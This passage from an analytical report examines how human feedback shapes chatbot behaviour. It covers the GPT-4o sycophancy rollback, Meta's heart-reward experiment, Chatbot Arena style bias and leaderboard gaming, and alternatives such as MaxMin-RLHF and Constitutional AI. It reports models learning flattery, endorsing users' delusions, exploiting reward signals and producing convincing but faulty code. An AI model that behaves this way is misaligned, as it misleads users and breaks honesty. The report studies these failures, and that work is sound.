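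OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

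OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*, report more bluntly that staff found they had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

A small change in the weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs reward 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.1 higher overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 lower. With τ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy gives the honest answer 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the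 second. The users and their ratings are the same in both cases. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example only illustrates how changes that look harmless separately could add up to a bad result.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the company had some warning, because some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. By both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users had liked it.

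By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. The March version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, let volunteers try some models early, and explore broader public input into ChatGPT's default behaviour. Most of these promises concern what OpenAI measures and whose objections can stop a release. Only the last two would bring in more or different people, and the early testers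 would still be self-selected.

### Two readings of the episode

The episode can be read as evidence that adding raters would not fix the problem. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, across every culture. If one in a thousand of them rated an answer each week, OpenAI would have 500,000 weekly raters, compared with about 40 in total for InstructGPT. But if people of all kinds enjoy praise, more ratings only measure that enjoyment more precisely.

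Defenders of better rater pools can reply that these raters selected themselves, and that users who click may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all users like an overblown compliment and half dislike it. If those who like it click thumbs-up 2% of the time and those who dislike it click thumbs-down 1% of the time, two thirds of the clicks will be approving, however many users the chatbot has. Users also rate their own conversations immediately, before they have seen how the advice turns out, and they may especially like agreement with prompts they wrote themselves, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. Their errors therefore lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. A representative panel judging strangers' conversations might have rejected the flattery.

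This reply is good, but self-selected clicks cannot explain everything. The A/B tests also measured how often people returned, and that measure included everyone who got the new version, even those who never clicked. If OpenAI assigned users to versions at random, as companies normally do in such tests, the higher return rate came from a fair sample of ChatGPT's users, and a better sample of clicks would not have changed it. The return rate might still be a poor measure of quality, since people can return daily to something that does them no good.

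After the release, the most vocal users complained at once. They were a self-selected group too, but unlike the raters, they could compare notes. Someone told privately that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but when many people post the same compliment they received for bad ideas, they can all see that it means nothing. This is only a possible explanation for why the public reaction differed from the test, but it fits the argument that diversity works more through discussion than through adding up votes.

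Any average rating can also miss rare harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A representative test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to change the average rating much, and some of them might rate the conversations that harmed them highly. Finding such harm takes a deliberate search by people who know what to look for.

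### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI has not published a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. Meta has published something closer to a controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. They then combined it with a safety reward and a helpfulness reward learned from expert raters' comparisons.

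The researchers trained three models that differed only in the weight given to hearts and randomly assigned users to them. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Average helpfulness score | Rate of safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

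With the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%. Users rarely give hearts, so this amounts to 28 more per 100,000 answers. For the middle model, the researchers' confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because they treated every prompt as independent although many came from the same people.

The helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale implies that expert raters would prefer the answer from the model without hearts about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the fall as 16%, but that percentage means little, because adding ten points to every answer's score would change it without changing the predicted preferences.

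The models trained on hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and started saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish, though no user had asked for this. Training introduced this error because goodbyes happened to coincide with hearts, and recruiting more users who end conversations with a heart would not remove it.

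The goodbyes were easy to notice, and Han and colleagues found that a lower weight kept them from becoming repetitive. A shift in tone is harder to object to, and this one may have hidden the heart reward model's worse weakness, which was that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The model also sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. The experiment did not measure whether the models agreed more with users' mistakes, so it is evidence about what users' reactions reward, but not direct evidence about sycophancy.

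The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who gave the feedback, because the kind of feedback changed too. Experts compared pairs of answers, while users reacted to single answers. All three models still used the expert ratings. Meta could have separated these effects by asking a random sample of users to make the same comparisons as the experts, then training one model on each group's choices. No developer seems to have published such a test on a deployed chatbot.

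The change in the kind of feedback may matter less than expected. In a side experiment on a public Anthropic dataset, Han and colleagues split up the pairs of answers, so that the reward model received only one answer to each prompt and whether raters had chosen it. Its accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 3%. But those ratings still came from contractors, who, unlike users, do not leave 99.9% of the answers they see unrated.

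### Competing for the public's votes

A model can also adapt to a crowd through a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking, so its scores for whole models work like a reward model's scores for single answers. Developers want their models to rank highly because customers and journalists follow the rankings.

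When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that it was not the model people could download. LMArena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the site's contests, and complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (The Decoder, 2025). The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and they often contained emoticons.

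The version that Meta had released then entered the ranking at 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental.

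The dispute was mostly about disclosure, but the drop of 30 places also matters here because two versions of the same Meta model got very different results from the same public. Tuning for conversation presumably accounts for much of the gap, though Meta did not publish how the versions differed. The voters were not necessarily wrong, since a pleasant conversation is worth something. But a developer choosing a model for legal research or coding could not tell from the ranking which qualities the votes had measured.

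*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their criticism of private testing is easy to check with arithmetic. A company that enters many versions and publishes only the best score will benefit from luck as well as quality. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Choosing the best of 27 versions is a form of best-of-N selection, with public votes in place of a reward model, and it can exploit voters' tastes even if nobody trains on the votes.

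Training on the site's data also helps. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data coming from Chatbot Arena. On a test built from the site's prompts and judged by GPT-4o, the model's win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned what this audience asks for and little else. That may be too strong, because fine-tuning on conversations rarely teaches a model many new facts, and a model could get much better at answering people without improving on MMLU.

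### Length, tone and substance in the votes

The site's operators have tried to separate style from substance without changing the voters. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, with s for a model's strength and γ for the effect of length, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B) + γ · z]))

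Here z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Suppose two models are equally strong, γ is 1, and one writes 600 tokens and the other 200. Then z is 0.5, and the wordier model wins 62% of the time. The ordinary formula would attribute that advantage to strength, while the extended one attributes it to length.

In the real votes, length mattered more than headings, bold text or lists. Once Li and colleagues adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. The same votes therefore produced different rankings depending on how the analysts used them.

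Arena later adjusted its rankings for emojis and emotional tone as well, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Llama 4's experimental version dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, with its plainer style, rose. A 64% win rate is a modest preference, but a model strongly optimised for it could adopt a very positive tone in almost every answer.

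These adjustments can go too far. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and an encouraging one may suit someone who needs encouragement. The analysts did not randomly vary length or tone, so they cannot fully separate the effect of style from that of quality. Votes still depend considerably on substance. In an unpublished draft, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average user's benefit from better models to improvements in the models' intelligence. For coding, the share is 71%.

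Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, so some of its results could reflect their habits. A rival leaderboard gives a partial check on whether a better-chosen public would care less about style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from verified users with one account each, of whom 32% lived in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Most took part in three or fewer comparisons, and they compared answers during conversations they were already having. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

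The preference for longer answers therefore extends beyond the enthusiasts on one website. It may still depend on the kind of person who signs up, since 89% of Scale AI's users had a college degree and their median age was 31. These users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, though it has little to do with whether an answer is right. More worryingly, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

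Small amounts of such feedback can affect training. *From Lists to Emojis* showed that less than 1% of biased data can give a reward model a significant bias towards certain formats. A developer can counter this by balancing the data or adjusting the score, as the leaderboards do. Han and colleagues checked that their heart reward barely correlated with length, and their models' answers stayed about as long as before. The answers still showed the cheerfulness and the goodbyes, because nobody had adjusted for those.

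### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. In preliminary tests on live use, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, according to a benchmark listing, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. Many users disliked the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some felt they had lost a friend, and that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI began letting people choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

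Some people were still attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day and that some of them protested. The 0.1% would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users that the *Times* gave for late 2025. Part of their disagreement with OpenAI is about taste, and letting users choose a personality can settle that part. It can't settle whether a chatbot should endorse a user's delusion, because a "friendly" setting could endorse it while a "candid" one refused.

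Anthropic has found that correcting a model's sycophancy can make it too negative. Claude Sonnet 5's 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But "wet blanket" answers, which Anthropic defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. A test that counted only flattery would have missed this increase. The two models differ in much more than their feedback, so the improvement cannot be credited to better raters or to a better way of using them.

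Developers also use material from users to test models, which avoids some of the problems of using it as a reward. Anthropic takes conversations about mental health struggles that people have shared through its feedback button, and has a newer model continue them from the point where an older one may have gone wrong. According to *GPT 5.5*, Zvi's commentary on that model's system card, OpenAI measured the model's false statements on real conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from actual use.

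In tests like these, users supply the difficult cases and someone else can decide what a good answer would be. One complaint can then expose a fault that would have been outweighed by a million satisfied ratings. However, people flag answers that annoy them or that they recognise as wrong. Someone whose bad idea the model has just praised has no reason to flag the answer, so developers have to look for sycophancy in conversations that nobody complained about.

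## Comparisons with other ways of combining or replacing human ratings

Judging whether recruiting more varied raters is the best response to RLHF's failures requires comparing it with the alternatives. Some researchers keep human ratings but change how training combines them. Others replace ratings of individual answers with written principles that an AI model applies, or with programs that check whether an answer is correct.

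### Protecting the worst-off group

A single reward model tends to serve minorities badly, and Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out a minimum for how badly. With unlimited data, a single reward model learns the average of all groups' preferences, weighted by the share of ratings each group supplies. Let η be one group's share and ε a measure of how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. Compared with a policy trained for that group alone, ordinary RLHF costs the group at least:

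constant × ε × (1 − η)

Suppose there are two groups, and one chooses A over B 90% of the time while the other does so 20% of the time. Then ε is 0.7. The product ε × (1 − η) is 0.63 for a group that supplies 10% of the ratings and 0.35 for one that supplies half. So recruiting more of the smaller group lowers its minimum loss by 44% but does not remove it. (The published proof sketch squares the gap between reward models, which seems to give the square of this product instead. The loss would still disappear only if the group supplied all the ratings.)

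Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but any single policy has to disappoint somebody when groups want incompatible answers. That includes the policy their own method produces, which changes who is disappointed.

It begins with a fixed number of reward models. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. Training then looks for the group with the lowest average score under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that score. The goal is to maximise:

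lowest group average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10. If we ignore the KL penalty and score each group's less preferred answer 0, a policy that gives A with probability p gives A's supporters an average of 3p and B's supporters 10(1 − p). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p of about 77%, where both groups get about 2.3. B's supporters do much better than under ordinary RLHF, which almost always gives A when τ is small. But average utility is about 2.3, compared with 4 if everyone got B. The result would be the same if B's supporters were 1% of users, because the rule ignores group size.

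The 77% depends on when two groups count as equally well off, which someone has to decide because comparisons cannot settle it. Adding the same number to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If each group's favourite answer scores 0 and the other answer scores −3 for one group and −10 for the other, the rule gives A only 23% of the time.

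In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. An 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because neither group cared much about the quality the other wanted, so one review could please both.

Their experiments with Tulu2-7B, a larger model, used groups with conflicting tastes, for example in how expert an answer should be. GPT-4 played the raters. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. With twice as many raters from the first group, this fell to 49%, and with ten times as many it fell to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers then trained policies on three such pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare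 their answers with those of the original model. Averaged over the three pairs, the win rates were:

| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, ten raters from the first group for each from the second | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| RLHF, two raters from the first group for each from the second | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| RLHF, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, equal numbers | 56.6% | 57.2% |

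This is the closest to a direct comparison between recruiting raters differently and combining ratings differently. Balancing a very lopsided pool of raters raised the second group's win rate by 7.5 points, and changing the method of combining ratings raised it by another 4.3. Recruitment helped more here, and it didn't lower the first group's win rate.

These win rates are imprecise, however, because each comes from about 50 prompts. Chance alone would typically move a win rate by about 7 points and the averages by about 4. Still, MaxMin-RLHF did better for the second group in all three pairs. The simulated raters were also unusually easy to sort, and the algorithm had put all of them in the right group after four rounds. People who contradict themselves would be harder to sort. The Tulu2 tests of MaxMin-RLHF also seem to have used only balanced pools, although a small minority has the most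 to gain from the method.

The rule protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If developers allow for two groups, a third with few members will probably be merged into one of them. If they allow for many, a handful of raters who enjoy abusive answers could form a group, and the rule would prioritize them whenever they were the least satisfied. A developer could exclude them, but would then be deciding which minorities deserve protection.

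### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Preserving disagreement makes sense only when raters want different things. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) studied raters that shared a goal but made mistakes. These "diverse" raters were 100 programs that judged simulated robots by the same true reward but differed in how short-sighted they were and how often they made mistakes, with error rates of up to 20%. The method reduces disagreement by keeping the reward model's scores within a narrow range and giving more weight to confident predictions, which improved the robots' performance. It would also suppress the preferences of people who wanted the robot to do something else.

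*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) aims to represent genuine disagreement by training several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as raters. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, about 70% of the reward models, by weight, should score A higher. The first reward model learns from the percentage of raters who prefer each response instead of from the majority's choice, and each further model learns to correct the remaining error. The method doesn't require rater identities or predefined groups.

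They tested it on four datasets, three of them with human ratings. Two to four reward models were enough to match the raters' splits on new prompts better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority. On a 70–30 split, the single model has a squared error of 0.09, while three equally weighted models that divide two to one have an error of about 0.001.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can also express a 70–30 split, as a score gap of about 0.85 points. Strong optimisation later removes the split by making the policy give the higher-scoring answer almost every time. With several reward models, developers can instead train a policy on each. A chatbot could then show several answers, pick the policy that suits the user, or choose a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Halpern and colleagues checked only that the reward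 models ranked answers differently, and did not train these policies.

Calibration also has drawbacks. It requires several people to rate each pair. The three human datasets averaged 3.5 to 7.6 raters per pair, whereas a single contractor judged most of InstructGPT's pairs. Many different mixtures of opinion can also produce the same percentages, so the reward models may not correspond to any real groups of people. To guard against extreme views, developers can drop reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, and the researchers prove that this can be done without losing much accuracy. This would remove a reward model that favours abuse, but it might also remove one that represents a small group with unusual but legitimate needs.

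*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a policy that gives each answer about as often as raters like it best. Comparisons between two answers do not show how many raters like an answer best, but they set an upper limit on that share. If 65% of raters prefer C to A, at most 35% can like A best. The method finds the lowest such limit for each answer and gives the answers in proportion to those limits.

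For the 23 raters in the earlier voting example, the limits are 35% for A, 48% for B and 43% for C. The policy therefore gives A 28% of the time, B 38% and C 34%, whereas 35% of raters rank A first, 39% B and 26% C. Each group still sees its favourite at least 79% as often as its size would justify. Under ordinary RLHF with a very small τ, the policy would almost always give C.

This proportionality makes the policy less popular on average. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues found that RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional policy's choice. They also applied the proportional method to a language model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with one trained by DPO, using GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. When the groups differed over style, the least-served group got its preferred kind of answer 50% as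 often as its size would justify, compared with 38% under DPO. When they differed over expertise, the proportional method made little difference, with 14% compared with 13% under DPO. In both cases, its win rate against the original model was less than one percentage point below DPO's.

Another option is to learn a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. But comparisons alone cannot determine how wide the range is. If each answer's score follows a bell curve, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by having raters also give coarse labels of an answer's quality.

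### Personalised rewards and their costs

A developer can also give different people different answers instead of looking for a compromise. Few users would supply enough ratings to train their own reward model, so most methods share information between users. In one version, used in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the developer trains a few reward functions for everybody and a set of weights for each rater. Suppose one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail. A short answer scores 3 for brevity and 0 for detail, and a long one scores 0 and 2. A rater with weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail gives the short answer 2.4 and the long one 0.4, so they prefer the short one. A rater with the opposite weights gives them 0.6 and 1.6, and prefers the long one. Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that the developer can then learn a new user's weights from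 only a few comparisons.

Methods that keep disagreement usually need more information about raters than ordinary training keeps:

| Method | What developers must know |
|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which ratings came from the same person, and how many groups to look for |
| Several calibrated reward models | How several people split on each pair |
| Proportional policy | How often each answer beats each of the others |
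| Separate policies for named groups | Which groups each rater and each user belongs to |
| Shared reward functions with personal weights | Which ratings came from the same person, and some ratings from each new user |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that information about who gave each rating is often missing. Collecting it creates a privacy problem, especially when raters are grouped by religion, health or politics.

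Adapting a policy to different users can help substantially when information about them is available. In the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, the worst-off group had a distortion (lower is better) of 1.08 under a policy that took account of users' groups, 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random, and 1.28 under Nash learning. Nash learning, which trained one policy for everybody, raised average satisfaction but left the worst-off group further from its best option than random choice did. Chatbots have much further to go in adapting to individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict what suits a particular person, found that leading models struggle to do so.

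Personalisation can also reinforce a user's mistakes. A reward model fitted to one person's choices can learn that they dislike correction as well as that they like concise answers. The direct evidence comes from a simpler method, telling a finished model about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the rise was due to the profile matching the user and not just to the extra text. The rise shrank to 2.4 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question.

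Other results are mixed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of nine models validated users' feelings more when they had personal information about them. But when users asked for open-ended advice, models with that information accepted the user's description of the problem less often. So personalisation does not have to make a model sycophantic. Developers could personalise tone, length and level of detail but not factual claims, although they would then need a way to distinguish users' tastes from their beliefs.

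### Principles applied by an AI model

Anthropic's researchers introduced the best-known replacement for human ratings in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness. For each pair of answers, they drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked the model which answer fitted it better. They then trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

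Using an AI model as the rater addresses some failures of the rater pool. The model doesn't tire, harmful text doesn't distress it as it can distress contractors, and it follows instructions that anyone can read. In tests with crowdworkers, models trained this way seemed more harmless than RLHF models of similar helpfulness, and they were less evasive.

Using principles does not fix the problems that arise after the comparisons. Suppose ten of the 16 principles favour answer A and six favour B. Over many draws, A wins 62.5% of comparisons, and the reward model reduces this conflict to a score gap of about 0.5 points. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the ideal policy gives A 99.4% of the time. The six principles that favour B then have almost no influence, as would a minority of human raters.

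Principles can also have side effects. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports signs that principles aimed at particular bad traits made a model less helpful. Crowdworkers also gave that model lower harmlessness ratings, because their instructions told them to penalise evasive answers when both answers were harmless. A model trained for helpfulness and on one general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, was nearly as harmless as one trained with a full constitution. In both cases, people judged the answers under instructions that told them what to penalise.

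The idea has since spread well beyond harmlessness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules. Anthropic said that Claude uses it to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. Rubrics work similarly, and their wording matters a great deal. Of the 20 qualities that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, supportiveness increased inappropriate agreement most, by six points. Its rubric favored answers to users that "validate their views" and deducted marks for challenging the user. The researchers had not mentioned sycophancy to the model that wrote the rubric.

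### Principles from the public

A company that writes its own principles replaces its raters with an even smaller group, its own staff. To widen that group, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

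The model trained on the public's principles did about as well as a similar model trained on Anthropic's on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and it showed less bias on nine social dimensions such as age and disability. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. It doesn't show that public principles work better than standard RLHF or ratings from the same 1,000 people, because the researchers didn't train a model with either method.

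The exercise was also a form of diversification. Unlike people who rate chatbot answers, participants could read other people's proposals before voting, though they did not debate them at length. Their influence depended on the organisers, who chose whom to invite, removed some statements, merged others and rewrote them in a form that could be used for training.

OpenAI has tried a lighter version, which it reported on in August 2025. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers to contested prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, it adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. Because OpenAI kept the final decision, the participants had what Coyne would call evidence to offer but no authority.

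### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace human ratings with automatic checks. A program compares a mathematics answer with a known solution, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward if the answer passes. Compliments to the user and a confident tone do not increase the reward, so this method addresses the problem of answers that persuade people without being right.

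Automatic checking worked in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where models trained for correctness misled people much less than models trained for approval. But the reward that made the models' faulty programs more convincing also came from an automatic check, which ran two simple tests. Training can go wrong in much the same way whether an automatic check or a human rater examines too little of the work.

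People still choose the problems, write the solutions and decide what the tests cover. A test may reward working code that nobody can maintain because the test's writer did not think about maintenance. No such test exists for whether a letter of condolence is kind or a summary of an abortion debate is fair. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, partly because training tends to exploit a learned reward model, but returned to preference-based reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Checkable rewards have therefore replaced ratings mostly on questions that have a right answer, while the dispute about diverse raters is mostly about questions that do not.

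### Whose judgement counts?

Defenders of human ratings can correctly reply that these alternatives only move the decision about whose judgement counts. Researchers wrote the 16 principles, and other people's writing and ratings shaped the AI model that applied them. Replacing human ratings can even concentrate influence. Only about 40 people rated answers for InstructGPT, but even fewer may write a constitution or a set of tests. AI feedback also makes it easy to extend these writers' influence, because a single sentence in a constitution can affect every comparison.

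Critics can answer that written judgements are easier to inspect. Anyone who reads the supportiveness rubric can see that it penalises disagreement with the user and can object before training begins, but nobody can work out the raters' rule by reading tens of thousands of rankings. People can also argue over a principle, amend it and train again, whereas they must discover an unwritten habit among raters before they can change it.

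That advantage is real but limited. The effect of a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" depends mostly on the AI model's idea of harm, which is as hard to read as a rater's. Developers would have to test how the model applies the principle to particular cases, and somebody would have to judge the results. Outsiders also gain nothing from rules and tests that companies keep private. RLHF could become easier to inspect too if developers published their raters' instructions and the percentage who chose each answer.

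Developers can combine human and AI ratings in one dataset. AI models can predict many people's choices, but they predict some people's much less accurately than others', so replacing raters entirely would leave those people poorly represented. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use AI labels for most comparisons and choose which comparisons get a limited number of human labels. When they gave priority to a designated group and to people whom the AI labels represented poorly, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predicted utility between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on people's actual choices. They did not ask people whether they liked the resulting model. If the result holds for real chatbots, the raters most worth recruiting are those whose answers AI models predict poorly, and demographic categories will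 identify them only roughly.
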